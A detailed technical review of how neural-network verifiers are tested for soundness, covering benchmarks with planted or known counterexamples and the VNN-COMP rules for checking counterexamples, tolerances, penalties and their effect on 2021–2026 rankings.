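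Another method passes each input through two ReLUs that both output zero as long as the input stays within its limits. The later layers then receive the same values everywhere in the region, so the designer can make them as large as desired without changing the answer.

A third method uses an optimisation solver to calculate a network's exact radius, the smallest change to the input that flips the label. The correct answer is "unsat" if ε is below this radius, and a counterexample exists if ε is above it.

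Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, all robust. Since "unsat" is always correct on such instances, they can reveal false "sat" answers but not false proofs. Marabou gave five false "sat" answers, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Setting ε to 99.9 percent of the exact radius was enough to make several verifiers report violations. If the exact radius is 0.01, ε is then 0.00999, which leaves a gap of 0.00001. A tool that accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the region can return a point beyond that gap, where the label does flip but the property doesn't apply.

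Some of the known answers are less certain than others. The solver that finds the exact radius also rounds, which matters when ε is within 0.01% of that radius. For 22 instances with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched the region numerically from 50 random starts for a point on the decision boundary. They kept the instance if they found none, which doesn't prove that none exists.

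Reversing the third recipe, by setting ε slightly above the exact radius, exposed a false proof. A popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, answered "unsat" although a counterexample had to exist. It mishandled properties with several alternatives. Suppose the violation is "Y1 ≥ Y0 or Y2 ≥ Y0", and class 1 can overtake class 0 but class 2 can't. The verifier checked the alternatives in turn and returned only the last result, which was "unsat", so it would have answered correctly if the order had been reversed.

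The bug appeared only when an optional solver step was switched on. Troxell and colleagues proposed returning "sat" as soon as one alternative is possible and "unsat" only after ruling out all of them, and the developers accepted this fix. Robustness properties normally contain one alternative for each wrong class, so the error could have affected ordinary instances.

### Rewriting a network without changing its answer

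*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) describes a tool, ReluSplitter, that rewrites existing networks, whereas all these other methods need new ones. ReluSplitter looks for ReLUs that are active throughout the region, which are easy for a verifier because it can treat them as linear. It replaces each one with several units that switch on and off within the region but together compute the same value.

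In Li and Nguyen's example, a ReLU's input z ranges from 3 to 7, so the ReLU always outputs z. The replacement uses an offset inside that range, here 4.5:

- p = ReLU(z − 4.5)
- q = ReLU(4.5 − z)
- output = ReLU(p − q + 4.5)

If z is 6, then p is 1.5, q is 0 and the output is 6. If z is 3, then p is 0, q is 1.5 and the output is 3. The network behaves as before, but four ReLUs can now switch instead of two, which raises the number of possible on-off combinations from four to 16. auto_LiRPA helps ReluSplitter choose its offsets. Li and Nguyen prove that the replacement is exact for any offset, so an error in that library could make the new instance easier than intended but couldn't change the answer.

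A developer can run a verifier on both versions and compare the results. If it returns "sat" for one and "unsat" for the other, one result is wrong, except in borderline cases that depend on rounding. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer beforehand, and running both networks on the reported counterexample usually shows which result is wrong.

Li and Nguyen tested 350 instances, some with four verifiers and some with two, and found no contradictory answers. The verifier nnenum sometimes crashed on rewritten networks whose originals it had solved, which suggests a bug but not a false proof. The rewritten instances were much harder, slowing verifiers by up to 185 times, and a verifier that times out gives no answer to compare.

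The comparison also misses any error that affects both versions equally. ReluSplitter rewrites only fully connected and convolutional layers, so a verifier with the pooling bug could give the same false proof for both versions.

### What each test can detect

| Test | Correct answer | Can it reveal a false proof? | Can it reveal a false "sat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench | sat on 206 planted instances, not supplied for 260 others | yes | only by checking the counterexample |
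| SAT ReLU | sat on 50, unsat on 50 | yes | yes |
| VeriStress-GT, the 225 instances | unsat | no | yes |
| VeriStress-GT, ε above the exact radius | sat | yes | only by checking the counterexample |
| ReluSplitter | same as the original network | if the two answers differ | if the two answers differ |

For detecting false proofs, SoundnessBench covers the widest range of layers, and its counterexamples are the hardest to find. SAT ReLU's answers are the most certain, but it uses only one simple architecture. ReluSplitter is the easiest to apply to networks that people already use. A developer who has just added support for a new type of layer would benefit most from training a SoundnessBench network that contains it.

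The competition uses its own version of SoundnessBench. According to Ladner and colleagues, it consists of a simple feedforward network and a residual network, which use only linear, convolutional and ReLU layers and some reshaping. All the false proofs that Zhou and colleagues found were on networks with pooling, tanh or transformer layers, so the competition's version could not have exposed those bugs.

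### How the choice of instances hides errors

Most benchmarks have no planted counterexamples, and their designers often remove the natural ones. The clearest example is the vision-transformer set, on which Marabou's false proofs went unchallenged in 2023. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, the designers excluded both the attackable images and those that a simple bounding method could verify. That left only instances with no easy answer either way, where a false proof is hardest to notice. The set's description in the 2026 report now includes a warning that the set may not reveal soundness problems, along with a reference to SoundnessBench.

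*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports, however, that the same team kept instances with adversarial examples in its CIFAR-100 set, about 18 percent of the total, to catch unsound results. With 100 images for each of two networks, that is about 36 instances. If a verifier gave false proofs on 5 percent of such instances, independently of one another, the set would have an 84 percent chance of catching it at least once, while the transformer set would almost never catch it.

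In practice the protection is weaker. SuperSimple's plain PGD attack found as many of these counterexamples in 2026 as any other tool, so a verifier that attacks first will rarely test its bounds on them. The retained instances are more useful for catching misread properties, because a verifier that parses a property incorrectly also runs its attack on the wrong property. It may then miss an easy counterexample and "prove" an instance that other tools have refuted.

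Other designers adjusted the instances in a power-grid benchmark until a simple PGD attack failed. James Ferlez drew the output limits for TLL Verify Bench, a set of small two-input networks, at random, favouring instances with counterexamples. Keeping about one attackable instance in five, as in the CIFAR-100 set, has little downside.

### Small networks, public answers and competing proposers

The networks in SoundnessBench have between 10 and 75 inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a verifier's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Zhou and colleagues compare their method to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program small artificial inputs to trigger bugs, and argue that larger networks would mostly produce timeouts. Even at this size, α,β-CROWN proved fewer than half of the regular instances on the convolutional ReLU networks. Their argument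 is convincing for errors in layer rules, because the same code handles large and small networks, but less convincing for errors that grow with network size, such as rounding in long sums or mistakes in managing millions of open cases.

Another weakness of public test sets is that developers can tune their tools to them, even unintentionally. SoundnessBench includes regular instances so that developers can't assume every instance has a counterexample. This helps only a little, because a tool that returns "unknown" on every small network would also pass. New instances are a better safeguard. Manino's program generates a different SAT ReLU set for each starting number, and VeriStress-GT can produce as many instances as needed. Evaluators can also train new SoundnessBench networks and keep the planted points secret. When Zhou and colleagues trained two of their networks five times each, between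 4 and 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden each time.

Planted counterexamples can also become obsolete if a new attack finds them, because verifiers that adopt the attack will return "sat" without attempting a proof. Zhou and colleagues suggest retraining the networks with the new attack in place of PGD.

The people who design the tests often also compete in them. Li and Nguyen say that verifier developers supply many of the competition's benchmarks, which has limited the benchmarks' variety. Nguyen himself works on NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer set, the CIFAR-100 set and the competition's version of SoundnessBench. Huan Zhang, the team's faculty adviser, also co-wrote the original SoundnessBench paper. Proposers know which instances have counterexamples and can favour layers that their own tool handles well.

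The original SoundnessBench shows no sign of favouring its authors' own tool, α,β-CROWN, since it exposed false proofs by that tool. SAT ReLU comes from a university that entered no verifier in 2026. For benchmarks with a public generator, organisers could remove much of a proposer's advantage by generating new instances after all teams have submitted their tools.

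## Deciding in a competition whether a counterexample counts

When one tool in VNN-COMP answers "sat" and another "unsat", the organisers usually can't check them against a known answer, because most instances don't have one. Since 2022 they have therefore required a tool that answers "sat", meaning that it found a violation, to submit a counterexample, and they run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered "unsat" loses points. If it is invalid or missing, the tool that answered "sat" loses points instead.

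The burden falls on "sat" because a counterexample is easy to check, while most tools have nothing to submit in support of an "unsat".

### A dispute that the wrong tool won

The rule can punish a correct answer, as it did in its first year. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report a dispute over instance 20 of Collins RUL CNN, a set of aircraft-maintenance networks. It went as follows:

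1. CGDTest answered "unsat" after 4.45 seconds.
2. α,β-CROWN answered "sat". No other tool settled the instance.
3. The organisers looked for α,β-CROWN's counterexample, but the competition version of the tool had not saved it to disk.
4. They penalised α,β-CROWN and accepted CGDTest's answer.
5. After the scoring, the α,β-CROWN team supplied a counterexample, and it was valid.

The organisers recorded the instance as "sat" but kept the penalty, and CGDTest kept its points. This false proof was the only "unsat" for which CGDTest got credit on that benchmark.

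The rule worked as intended on instance 8 of the CIFAR bias field image benchmark. α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet each found a counterexample within five seconds. CGDTest and VeraPak, which had answered "unsat" on the other 71 instances, both received a penalty.

If no tool finds a counterexample, however, every "unsat" earns full points. CGDTest's developers describe it as a testing program that searches for violations by gradient descent, and mention no method of proof. Yet on a 2022 benchmark of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images, it got credit for 95 proofs, against 69 for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. It also received three penalties, which account for the rest of the 98 instances, so it probably answered "unsat" every time. Despite the penalties, it came second on that benchmark. The designers had removed the images that a PGD attack could break, which left few counterexamples for other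 tools to find.

In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that if a benchmark has no violated instances, nobody can show that a tool is unsound, even if it immediately answers "unsat" to everything. They suggest requiring a share of violated instances in every benchmark and adding a category for tools that only search for counterexamples.

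Known answers would also help when a designer has planted a counterexample that no entrant finds. The burden-of-proof rule then lets a false proof pass, even though the designer could refute it at once. The organisers said in both 2025 and 2026 that they would explore using known answers in such cases.

### From voting to evidence

The first competition, in 2020, had no winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own hardware and reported the results, so a wrong answer could not affect a ranking.

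In 2021 the organisers ran the tools themselves and awarded points, but they did not require counterexamples. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) considered two ways to resolve disagreements between tools. One was a majority vote. The other, "odd one out", marked an answer wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others, and ignored the instance if only two tools answered. The scoring script published with VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* also has a setting that ignores every conflict.

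The choice affected third place. The tools OVAL and ERAN were less than one point apart under one way of measuring start-up time, and the organisers gave both third place. Brix and colleagues later described the 2021 method as a majority vote, but the benchmark scores in the 2021 report use "odd one out".

Neither method involves checking evidence. The scores for one set of 60 digit-recognition instances imply that Marabou claimed violations on 26 instances where no other tool did. NNV claimed proofs on seven where several other tools reported violations. The organisers marked all 33 answers wrong, probably correctly, but running the network on Marabou's 26 claimed violations would have settled those cases.

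Voting is also unreliable when tools share code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did when both gave false proofs on pooling networks. If a third tool had found a real counterexample on those networks, it would have lost the vote two to one, and "odd one out" would also have marked it wrong. Bak and colleagues called both methods imperfect and recommended a standard format for counterexamples.

The organisers introduced that format in 2022, made the files compulsory and ended voting. They also stopped running their own attack. In 2021 they had used random tests and a simple adversarial attack to find easy violations, which earned one point instead of ten. The 2021 results list an entry called randgen, apparently the organisers' own program, which found 33 violations, 28 of them on aircraft-advisory networks. The rules for 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 mention no such attack, so it is now up to the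 entrants to expose false proofs.

Each of the new files was supposed to contain an input and the network's output on it. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, some tools omitted the output, and others gave one that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The rules were unclear about how to handle these cases. The organisers ignored all submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs, though an appendix ranks the tools with penalties for missing or incorrect outputs.

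Ignoring the reported outputs is reasonable, because the input alone determines whether the property fails. But if a tool reports, say, an output of −0.3 and the runtime computes −0.5, the tool has probably misread the network, and its proofs about that network are suspect too.

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* kept the standard format and the requirement for counterexamples.

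### A millionth that changed 433 verdicts

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded differently. A violation that a tool found during the competition could therefore disappear when the organisers checked it, so they scored everything twice. One set of results required an actual violation in the evaluation environment. The other also accepted inputs that missed a violation by no more than 0.000001.

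| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no incorrect results under either method. For each tool in the table, the number of accepted "unsat" answers fell by exactly as much as the number of incorrect results rose. The tolerance thus turned 433 accepted proofs into errors. It also moved nnenum ahead of NNV into fifth place. The number of "sat" answers did not change for any tool, which suggests that borderline counterexamples already earned points without the tolerance but could not yet refute anyone.

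SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433 changes, and its "unsat" answers rest on sampling, so many of them may well have been wrong. The other 51 came from tools that normally compute bounds. Some of those proofs may have been false, with violations that the organisers missed because of rounding. Others may have been correct, with an opposing "counterexample" that passed only because of the tolerance. The totals don't show how many cases were of each kind, and the 2025 report calls for the community to discuss how future competitions should handle them.

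### How a tolerance can make both answers right

Ladner and colleagues say that earlier editions allowed counterexamples to miss the constraints by a fixed amount, though the rules sections for 2022 and 2023 don't give a figure. They explain that any such allowance changes the question, because relaxing the constraints may give a counterexample to an instance that had none.

If the toy network's constant is 2.00005, then h = 2.00005 − r₁ − r₂. The sum of r₁ and r₂ never exceeds 2, so h never falls below 0.00005, the property holds, and "unsat" is the right answer. But if the checker accepts any h up to 0.0001 as a violation, the input (1, 0.1) passes as a counterexample, because it gives h = 0.00005. The instance then has both a correct proof and an accepted counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. If an accepted counterexample also refutes other tools' "unsat" answers, as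 in the tolerant scoring of 2025, the verifier with the correct proof loses points.

A tolerance on the inputs is harder to control because the network can magnify it. If each input may exceed its limit by 0.0001, a tool can submit the point (1.0001, 0.1), where h is 2.00005 − 2.0002 = −0.00015. The output violates the property, but the point is outside the region. This network doubles the excess, but one whose output changes 1,000 times as fast as its input would turn 0.0001 into an output change of 0.1. Even without magnification, an allowance of 0.0001 is not negligible in image benchmarks, where it would extend a box with ε = 1/255 by 2.5 percent of ε in every direction.

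### The 2026 rule

For 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs and limited what a tolerance on outputs could do. They check a counterexample in four steps:

1. They take the input from the submitted file and ignore any output.
2. They compare the input with the original property file. It must satisfy every input constraint exactly.
3. They run the network on it in a fixed environment: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on a CPU. This is the reference run.
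4. They compare the resulting output with the output constraints.

If the output meets the constraints exactly, the counterexample is CORRECT. The tool earns full points, and the counterexample refutes every "unsat" answer on that instance. If the output misses the constraints by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample is CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. The tool still earns full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise other tools.

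Four submissions for the toy network with the constant 1.5 show the difference. The region is again the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a counterexample must have h ≤ 0.

| Submitted input | h in the reference run | Result for the tool | Refutes an "unsat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | −0.5 | full points | yes |
| (0.749985, 0.1) | 0.00003 | full points, with tolerance | no |
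| (0.7499, 0.1) | 0.0002 | incorrect | no |
| (1.00001, 0.1) | −0.50002 | incorrect | no |

Ladner and colleagues don't discuss misses like those in the bottom two rows. But neither input fits an accepted class, and the only other outcome they mention is a penalty for an incorrect result, so the tool would presumably be penalized.

This network has counterexamples, so "sat" is the right answer in all four rows. A tool can lose points for a correct answer if its counterexample is bad, as α,β-CROWN did in 2022. The input (1.00001, 0.1) is an especially unlucky case because (1, 0.1) would have worked.

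Developers can easily make this mistake because PGD often ends on the edge of the region and many limits have no exact binary form. The closest 32-bit floating-point number to 0.1, for example, is about 0.1000000015. If a tool moves an input to an upper limit of 0.1 and writes out all the digits, a checker that compares those digits with the decimal in the property file will find the input out of bounds. Moving the input slightly inward before saving it avoids the problem, as long as the developer then checks that the violation remains.

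A tool also benefits from searching further after it finds a borderline counterexample. Reaching (0.749985, 0.1) already earns it full points under the 2026 rule, but one more step to the right would give it a counterexample that also refutes its rivals' false proofs.

Under the new rule, contradictory answers can still both earn points. With the constant 2.00005, a tool that proves the property gets full points, and so does a tool that submits (1, 0.1), where h is 0.00005. However, the false "sat" can no longer lower the first tool's score.

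The effect of the tolerance also depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but shrinks a lead of 0.05 to 0.00005. An input on which the correct class still leads could then count as a counterexample. A tolerance relative to the size of the scores would avoid this, though the organisers would have to decide how to measure that size for each property.

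### What the reference run cannot settle

The reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it may differ from the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume. When a counterexample is very close to the boundary, rounding can still determine its class.

In the toy network with the constant 2, the input (1, 0.3) gives h = 0 in exact arithmetic, so it is a valid counterexample. In 32-bit arithmetic, r₁ comes out slightly too small. A program that first adds r₁ and r₂ rounds the total to 2 and gets h = 0. A program that starts with 2 and subtracts the two values one at a time gets about 0.00000006. Both are normal ways to compute a layer. The counterexample refutes every "unsat" on the instance if it is checked with the first program but none if it is checked with the second, so a false proof could survive because of the order of operations.

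Rounding can also produce a counterexample to a true property. For a very large ω, the sum ω + 1 − ω is exactly 1 but can evaluate to 0 in 32-bit floating point. If the property is that the sum stays above 0.5, it holds, but any input in the region is a clear counterexample in a runtime that computes 0. The organisers would then penalise a verifier whose proof is correct in exact arithmetic. Someone who plans to deploy the network in that runtime would probably agree with them, because the output there is 0.

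The hardware in the reference environment can also vary. The organisers fixed the software versions, but each reference run uses the CPU of the machine type that the tool's team chose. Ten of the 2026 entrants chose one type and three chose another. Two teams could therefore, in principle, submit the same borderline input and receive different verdicts. Running every counterexample on one machine type would remove this difference, but the verdict would still depend on rounding.

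The 2025 report suggests research into counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware. The organisers could encourage such counterexamples by requiring a minimum margin, for example h ≤ −0.0001, before a counterexample refutes an "unsat". That would protect correct proofs from small rounding errors. It would also disqualify genuine counterexamples that only just meet the constraints, including every one in SAT ReLU, where an input can at best meet both output limits exactly.

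## Penalties and what they have caught

After checking the counterexamples, the organisers score the answers. A correct "sat" or "unsat" earns 10 points, and an incorrect result loses 150. "Unknown", a timeout and a crash all earn nothing.

The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. The final score is the sum of these rescaled scores, so every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. SafeNLP, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification instances, counts as much as Cersyve, a set of 12 instances about control systems. The regular track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so a perfect score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0, and vibecheck came second with 2,278.6.

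Because of the rescaling, the effect of a mistake on the final score depends on the benchmark. The best tools earned 10,800 points on safeNLP, so an error there lowers the final score by 1.4 points. On Cersyve, the best total was 120 points, which is less than one penalty. nnenum gave three correct answers and one incorrect answer there, for a total of −120.

Ladner and colleagues publish every negative total as a score of 0. This floor has a large effect, though the rules section doesn't mention it.

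### When a guess pays

A tool that can't settle an instance can answer "unknown" or guess. Guessing "sat" is pointless, because a "sat" without a valid counterexample costs 150 points. Guessing "unsat" is different, since it costs points only if another tool submits a counterexample. If the probability of that is p, the guess earns on average

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p.

This is positive when p is below 1/16, or 6.25 percent. In 2021 and 2022 the penalty for an incorrect result was 100 points, so the break-even point was 1/11, or about 9 percent. The organisers raised the penalty to 150 in 2023 and have kept it there. The early rules also gave up to two extra points for speed, which favoured instant guesses. Under the 2025 and 2026 rules, a tool that meets the time limit gets no extra points for being faster.

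Here p is the chance of being caught, which can be far lower than the chance of being wrong. Suppose a tool guesses "unsat" on 100 instances, 20 of which have counterexamples, and other tools find 5 of those. The tool earns 950 points and loses 750, for a net gain of 200 despite 20 wrong answers. If the other tools find 10, it has a net loss of 600. The penalty discourages guessing only where other tools are good at finding counterexamples.

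### A program that always answers "unsat"

The break-even applies only to tools that have points to lose. A tool that would otherwise score 0 on a benchmark can guess on every instance without lowering its score, because the floor is 0.

Based on the 2026 results, an extra entrant that printed "unsat" for every instance in the regular track would have a final score of about 475, more than SobolBox's 450.8 and slightly less than nnenum's 489.3. It would score 100 on each of the four benchmarks where no tool had a counterexample accepted (NN4Sys, VGGNet16, YOLO and the vision transformers). On LinearizeNN, where 1 of the 60 instances has a counterexample, it would earn 590 points and lose 150, for a score of 73. On nearly all the other benchmarks its total would be negative, and the floor would raise it to 0.

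Without the floor, the same program would lose about 881 points on safeNLP alone. Among the real entrants, SuperSimple would drop from ninth place to tenth, behind ACT, and SobolBox would overtake nnenum.

There is still a case for limiting how much a team can lose on one benchmark. Agate, whose submission had a bug in the code that processes counterexamples, ended safeNLP with −97,530 points, or −903 after rescaling. No team could make up for that on other benchmarks, and developers might stop entering benchmarks on which they haven't tested their tool. A floor of −100 instead of 0 would limit the loss while still heavily penalizing blind guessing.

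### How other competitions punish errors

SV-COMP, the annual competition for programs that verify ordinary software, uses almost the same ratio of penalty to reward. A correct proof scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of losing the 32 points is below 1/17. But SV-COMP's test programs come with expected verdicts, so a wrong proof loses points even if no other tool can refute it. The chance of losing points is therefore the chance that the proof is wrong.

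SV-COMP also asks that a proof come with a witness, a file of hints that helps a second program confirm the result. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), the organisers recently cut the processor time for checking such a witness from 15 minutes to 5.

SMT-COMP, the competition for general logic solvers, is stricter. It ranks solvers by fewest errors and uses the number of solved instances only to break ties. If VNN-COMP had ranked its whole regular track this way in 2026, vibecheck would have won, and α,β-CROWN, with one incorrect result, would have finished behind all five tools that had none. But VNN-COMP counts a badly rounded counterexample as an error, just like a false proof, so this ranking could demote a tool for a correct answer.

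### Marabou's proofs in 2023

The penalty failed for Marabou's vision-transformer results. In 2023, Marabou claimed proofs for all 200 instances (100 images for each of two networks), which were worth 2,000 points. Thirteen counterexamples would have pushed that total below zero, but no participant produced any, partly because the designers had removed the images that a strong attack could break.

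The error was discovered only after the competition, and Zhou and colleagues reproduced it on their small transformers with planted counterexamples. The 2024 version of Marabou did not support those transformers, and Marabou is not among the 2025 or 2026 entrants.

The vision-transformer set stayed in the competition with a warning added. The rules still have no procedure for taking back points when an error is found later. The organisers had already left the scores unchanged in 2022, when α,β-CROWN's missing counterexample arrived too late.

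### The 2026 penalties

Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track in 2026. Agate had 955 of them, while Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had none. The published list is headed "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", so the count includes both false proofs and "sat" results whose counterexample is invalid or missing. Those "sat" results may still be the right answer.

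The last column of this table is partly inference, explained below.

| Tool | Penalties | Where | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP | mostly faulty counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere | unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | probably false proofs |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on Dist Shift, 3 on ACAS Xu | 3 faulty counterexamples, 7 unclear |
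| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | probably false proofs |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | unclear |

Seven of the thirteen tools had also competed in 2025, when the organisers scored everything both with and without a small tolerance. The 2025 places are from the scoring without the tolerance, as given in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

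| Tool | Incorrect in 2025, no tolerance | Incorrect in 2025, with tolerance | Incorrect in 2026 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

The benchmarks and the rules for accepting a counterexample changed between the two years, so a rise in this table may not mean that a tool became less sound.

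### Telling false proofs from faulty counterexamples

Comparing tools' results on the same instance can explain some penalties. If the organisers accepted one tool's "unsat", nobody had submitted a valid counterexample. Any other tool penalised on that instance must therefore have answered "sat" with an invalid counterexample or none.

All three of ACT's penalties on ACAS Xu are of this kind, because they fell on instances with accepted proofs. Its seven penalties on Dist Shift could be for either bad counterexamples or false proofs. Six tools settled that whole benchmark, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. ACT got credit for all 64 proofs, so its penalties fell on instances that do have counterexamples.

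Agate's totals support the developer's explanation that the bug in the counterexample code caused its penalties. Agate received no credit for any "sat" answer on any benchmark. On safeNLP it had 661 penalties, while SuperSimple's plain PGD attack found 662 valid counterexamples, so Agate's attack had probably found nearly all the same violations but output the counterexamples incorrectly. If those 661 had been valid, Agate would have matched SuperSimple's safeNLP score of 76.2 instead of scoring 0.

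That bug probably doesn't explain all of Agate's penalties. Agate had 15 on the power-grid benchmark ML4ACOPF, where α,β-CROWN proved all but 7 of the 69 instances, so at least eight of the 15 must be "sat" answers on instances with an accepted proof. The same arithmetic gives at least five such answers on cGAN, a set of image-generating networks, and at least one on NN4Sys. The bug damages valid counterexamples, and an instance with no violation has none to damage. These 14 or more answers therefore suggest a second fault, unless the accepted proofs are false.

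The largest unresolved group of penalties is on safeNLP, where NeuralSAT had 86 and nnenum had 54. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each settled every instance, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. In the instance-by-instance results, all of NeuralSAT's and nnenum's penalties between instances 785 and 998 are on instances with a valid counterexample. Both explanations are possible there.

The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. SafeNLP was in the competition both years, yet in 2025 NeuralSAT had only 5 incorrect results across all benchmarks, or 17 with the tolerance. Since 2026, however, a counterexample has had to satisfy every input limit exactly. SafeNLP's limits come from numerical representations of sentences, which rarely have an exact short form, so a counterexample on the edge of the region could easily end up just outside it after rounding. If the listed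 version is accurate, many of the 86 penalties may be for correct "sat" answers whose inputs fell slightly outside the limits. The team could settle the question by publishing the answers and checking the submitted inputs against the limits.

SobolBox's two penalties were more likely for false proofs than for invalid counterexamples. It answered all 21 cGAN instances, and both penalties were on instances that have valid counterexamples. The organisers accepted its counterexamples on ten other cGAN instances. It runs the network directly on every point it tries, but it bases its "unsat" answers only on sampled outputs.

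### Results on the two sets built to test soundness

SoundnessBench contains counterexamples trained to escape attacks, and SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas whose answers are known. Both were in the regular track in 2026. The table lists accepted "unsat" answers, accepted "sat" answers and penalties, in that order.

| Tool | SoundnessBench (60 instances) | SAT ReLU (100 instances) |
|---|---|---|
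| vibecheck | 14 / 39 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 / 7 / 0 | 39 / 50 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 / 13 / 8 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| CORA | 14 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 49 / 1 |
| n2v | 0 / 14 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 / 0 / 0 | 31 / 34 / 14 |
| Bright | no result | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| ACT | no result | 1 / 50 / 0 |
| NNV | no result | 0 / 50 / 0 |
| SobolBox | no result | 0 / 49 / 0 |
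| nnenum | no result | 3 / 28 / 0 |
| Agate | no result | 1 / 0 / 42 |

In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the SoundnessBench instances, so the other 46 probably have counterexamples. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none of them, as the benchmark's designers intended, but α,β-CROWN found 45 and vibecheck found 39. A tool can lose points for a false proof only if some entrant finds the planted counterexample. Since entrants found nearly all of them, a false proof on this benchmark would very likely have been caught.

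NeuralSAT received eight penalties. They may have been for false proofs that another tool refuted or for invalid counterexamples, and the score totals are consistent with either. The totals also leave both explanations open for α,β-CROWN's single penalty, which cost it first place on a benchmark its own team had proposed. It scored 440 points to vibecheck's 530, but would have scored 590 without the penalty.

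SuperSimple's results on SAT ReLU are the strangest in the table. It got credit for 31 proofs, although it never splits an instance into cases. ACT, nnenum, NNV and n2v use more elaborate methods but got credit for only four proofs combined.

The structure of the networks suggests that SuperSimple's proofs had no valid basis. A counterexample must satisfy y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, where y₂ is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs. When every input is 0.5, y₁ is exactly 1 for every formula, so this point is ruled out only because y₂ is positive. But bound propagation replaces ReLU(2x − 1) with a linear upper bound, which is x for inputs between 0 and 1. The lower bound on each term of y₂ is then x − x = 0. Before any split, the bounds therefore allow y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 at this point for all 100 formulas, with or without a solution.

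A correct calculation of this kind should always return "unknown". Because the bounds exactly equal the limit, a tiny rounding error or a mishandled tie could change the result to "unsat". This would explain both the 31 accepted proofs and the 14 penalties. SuperSimple's attack missed 16 of the 50 satisfiable instances, enough for 14 of them to have received false proofs. Bad counterexamples are a less likely cause, since the input limits are 0 and 1, which computers store exactly, and the rules allow output errors of up to 0.0001.

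If this is right, the 31 accepted answers were correct only because those formulas happened to have no solution. SuperSimple received 310 points for them and lost 2,100 for the 14 errors. Its total was −1,450, so it scored 0 on the benchmark. Here the penalty worked as it should, because the answers were known to be evenly split and almost every other tool could find the counterexamples.

### How the penalties changed the ranking

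PyRAT placed third in 2026 with 1,813.6 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points on safeNLP by solving 963 instances correctly, but lost 12,900 to 86 penalties. On SoundnessBench it earned 270 points and lost 1,200. Both totals were negative, so it scored 0 on both benchmarks.

If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on the 94 instances with penalties, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and 50.9 on SoundnessBench. The extra 140 points would have raised its total to about 1,866 and put it in third place. Avoiding the safeNLP penalties alone would have been enough, though only by about one point. If the 94 results were correct "sat" answers with faulty counterexamples, a few lines of code that move each input slightly inward would have been enough for a top-three finish.

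The floor also meant that NeuralSAT's last 21 penalties on safeNLP had no effect on the ranking. After 64 penalties it would still have had 30 points, and the 65th would have brought its score to 0. With that many errors on a benchmark, a moderately unreliable verifier gets the same final score as a useless one.

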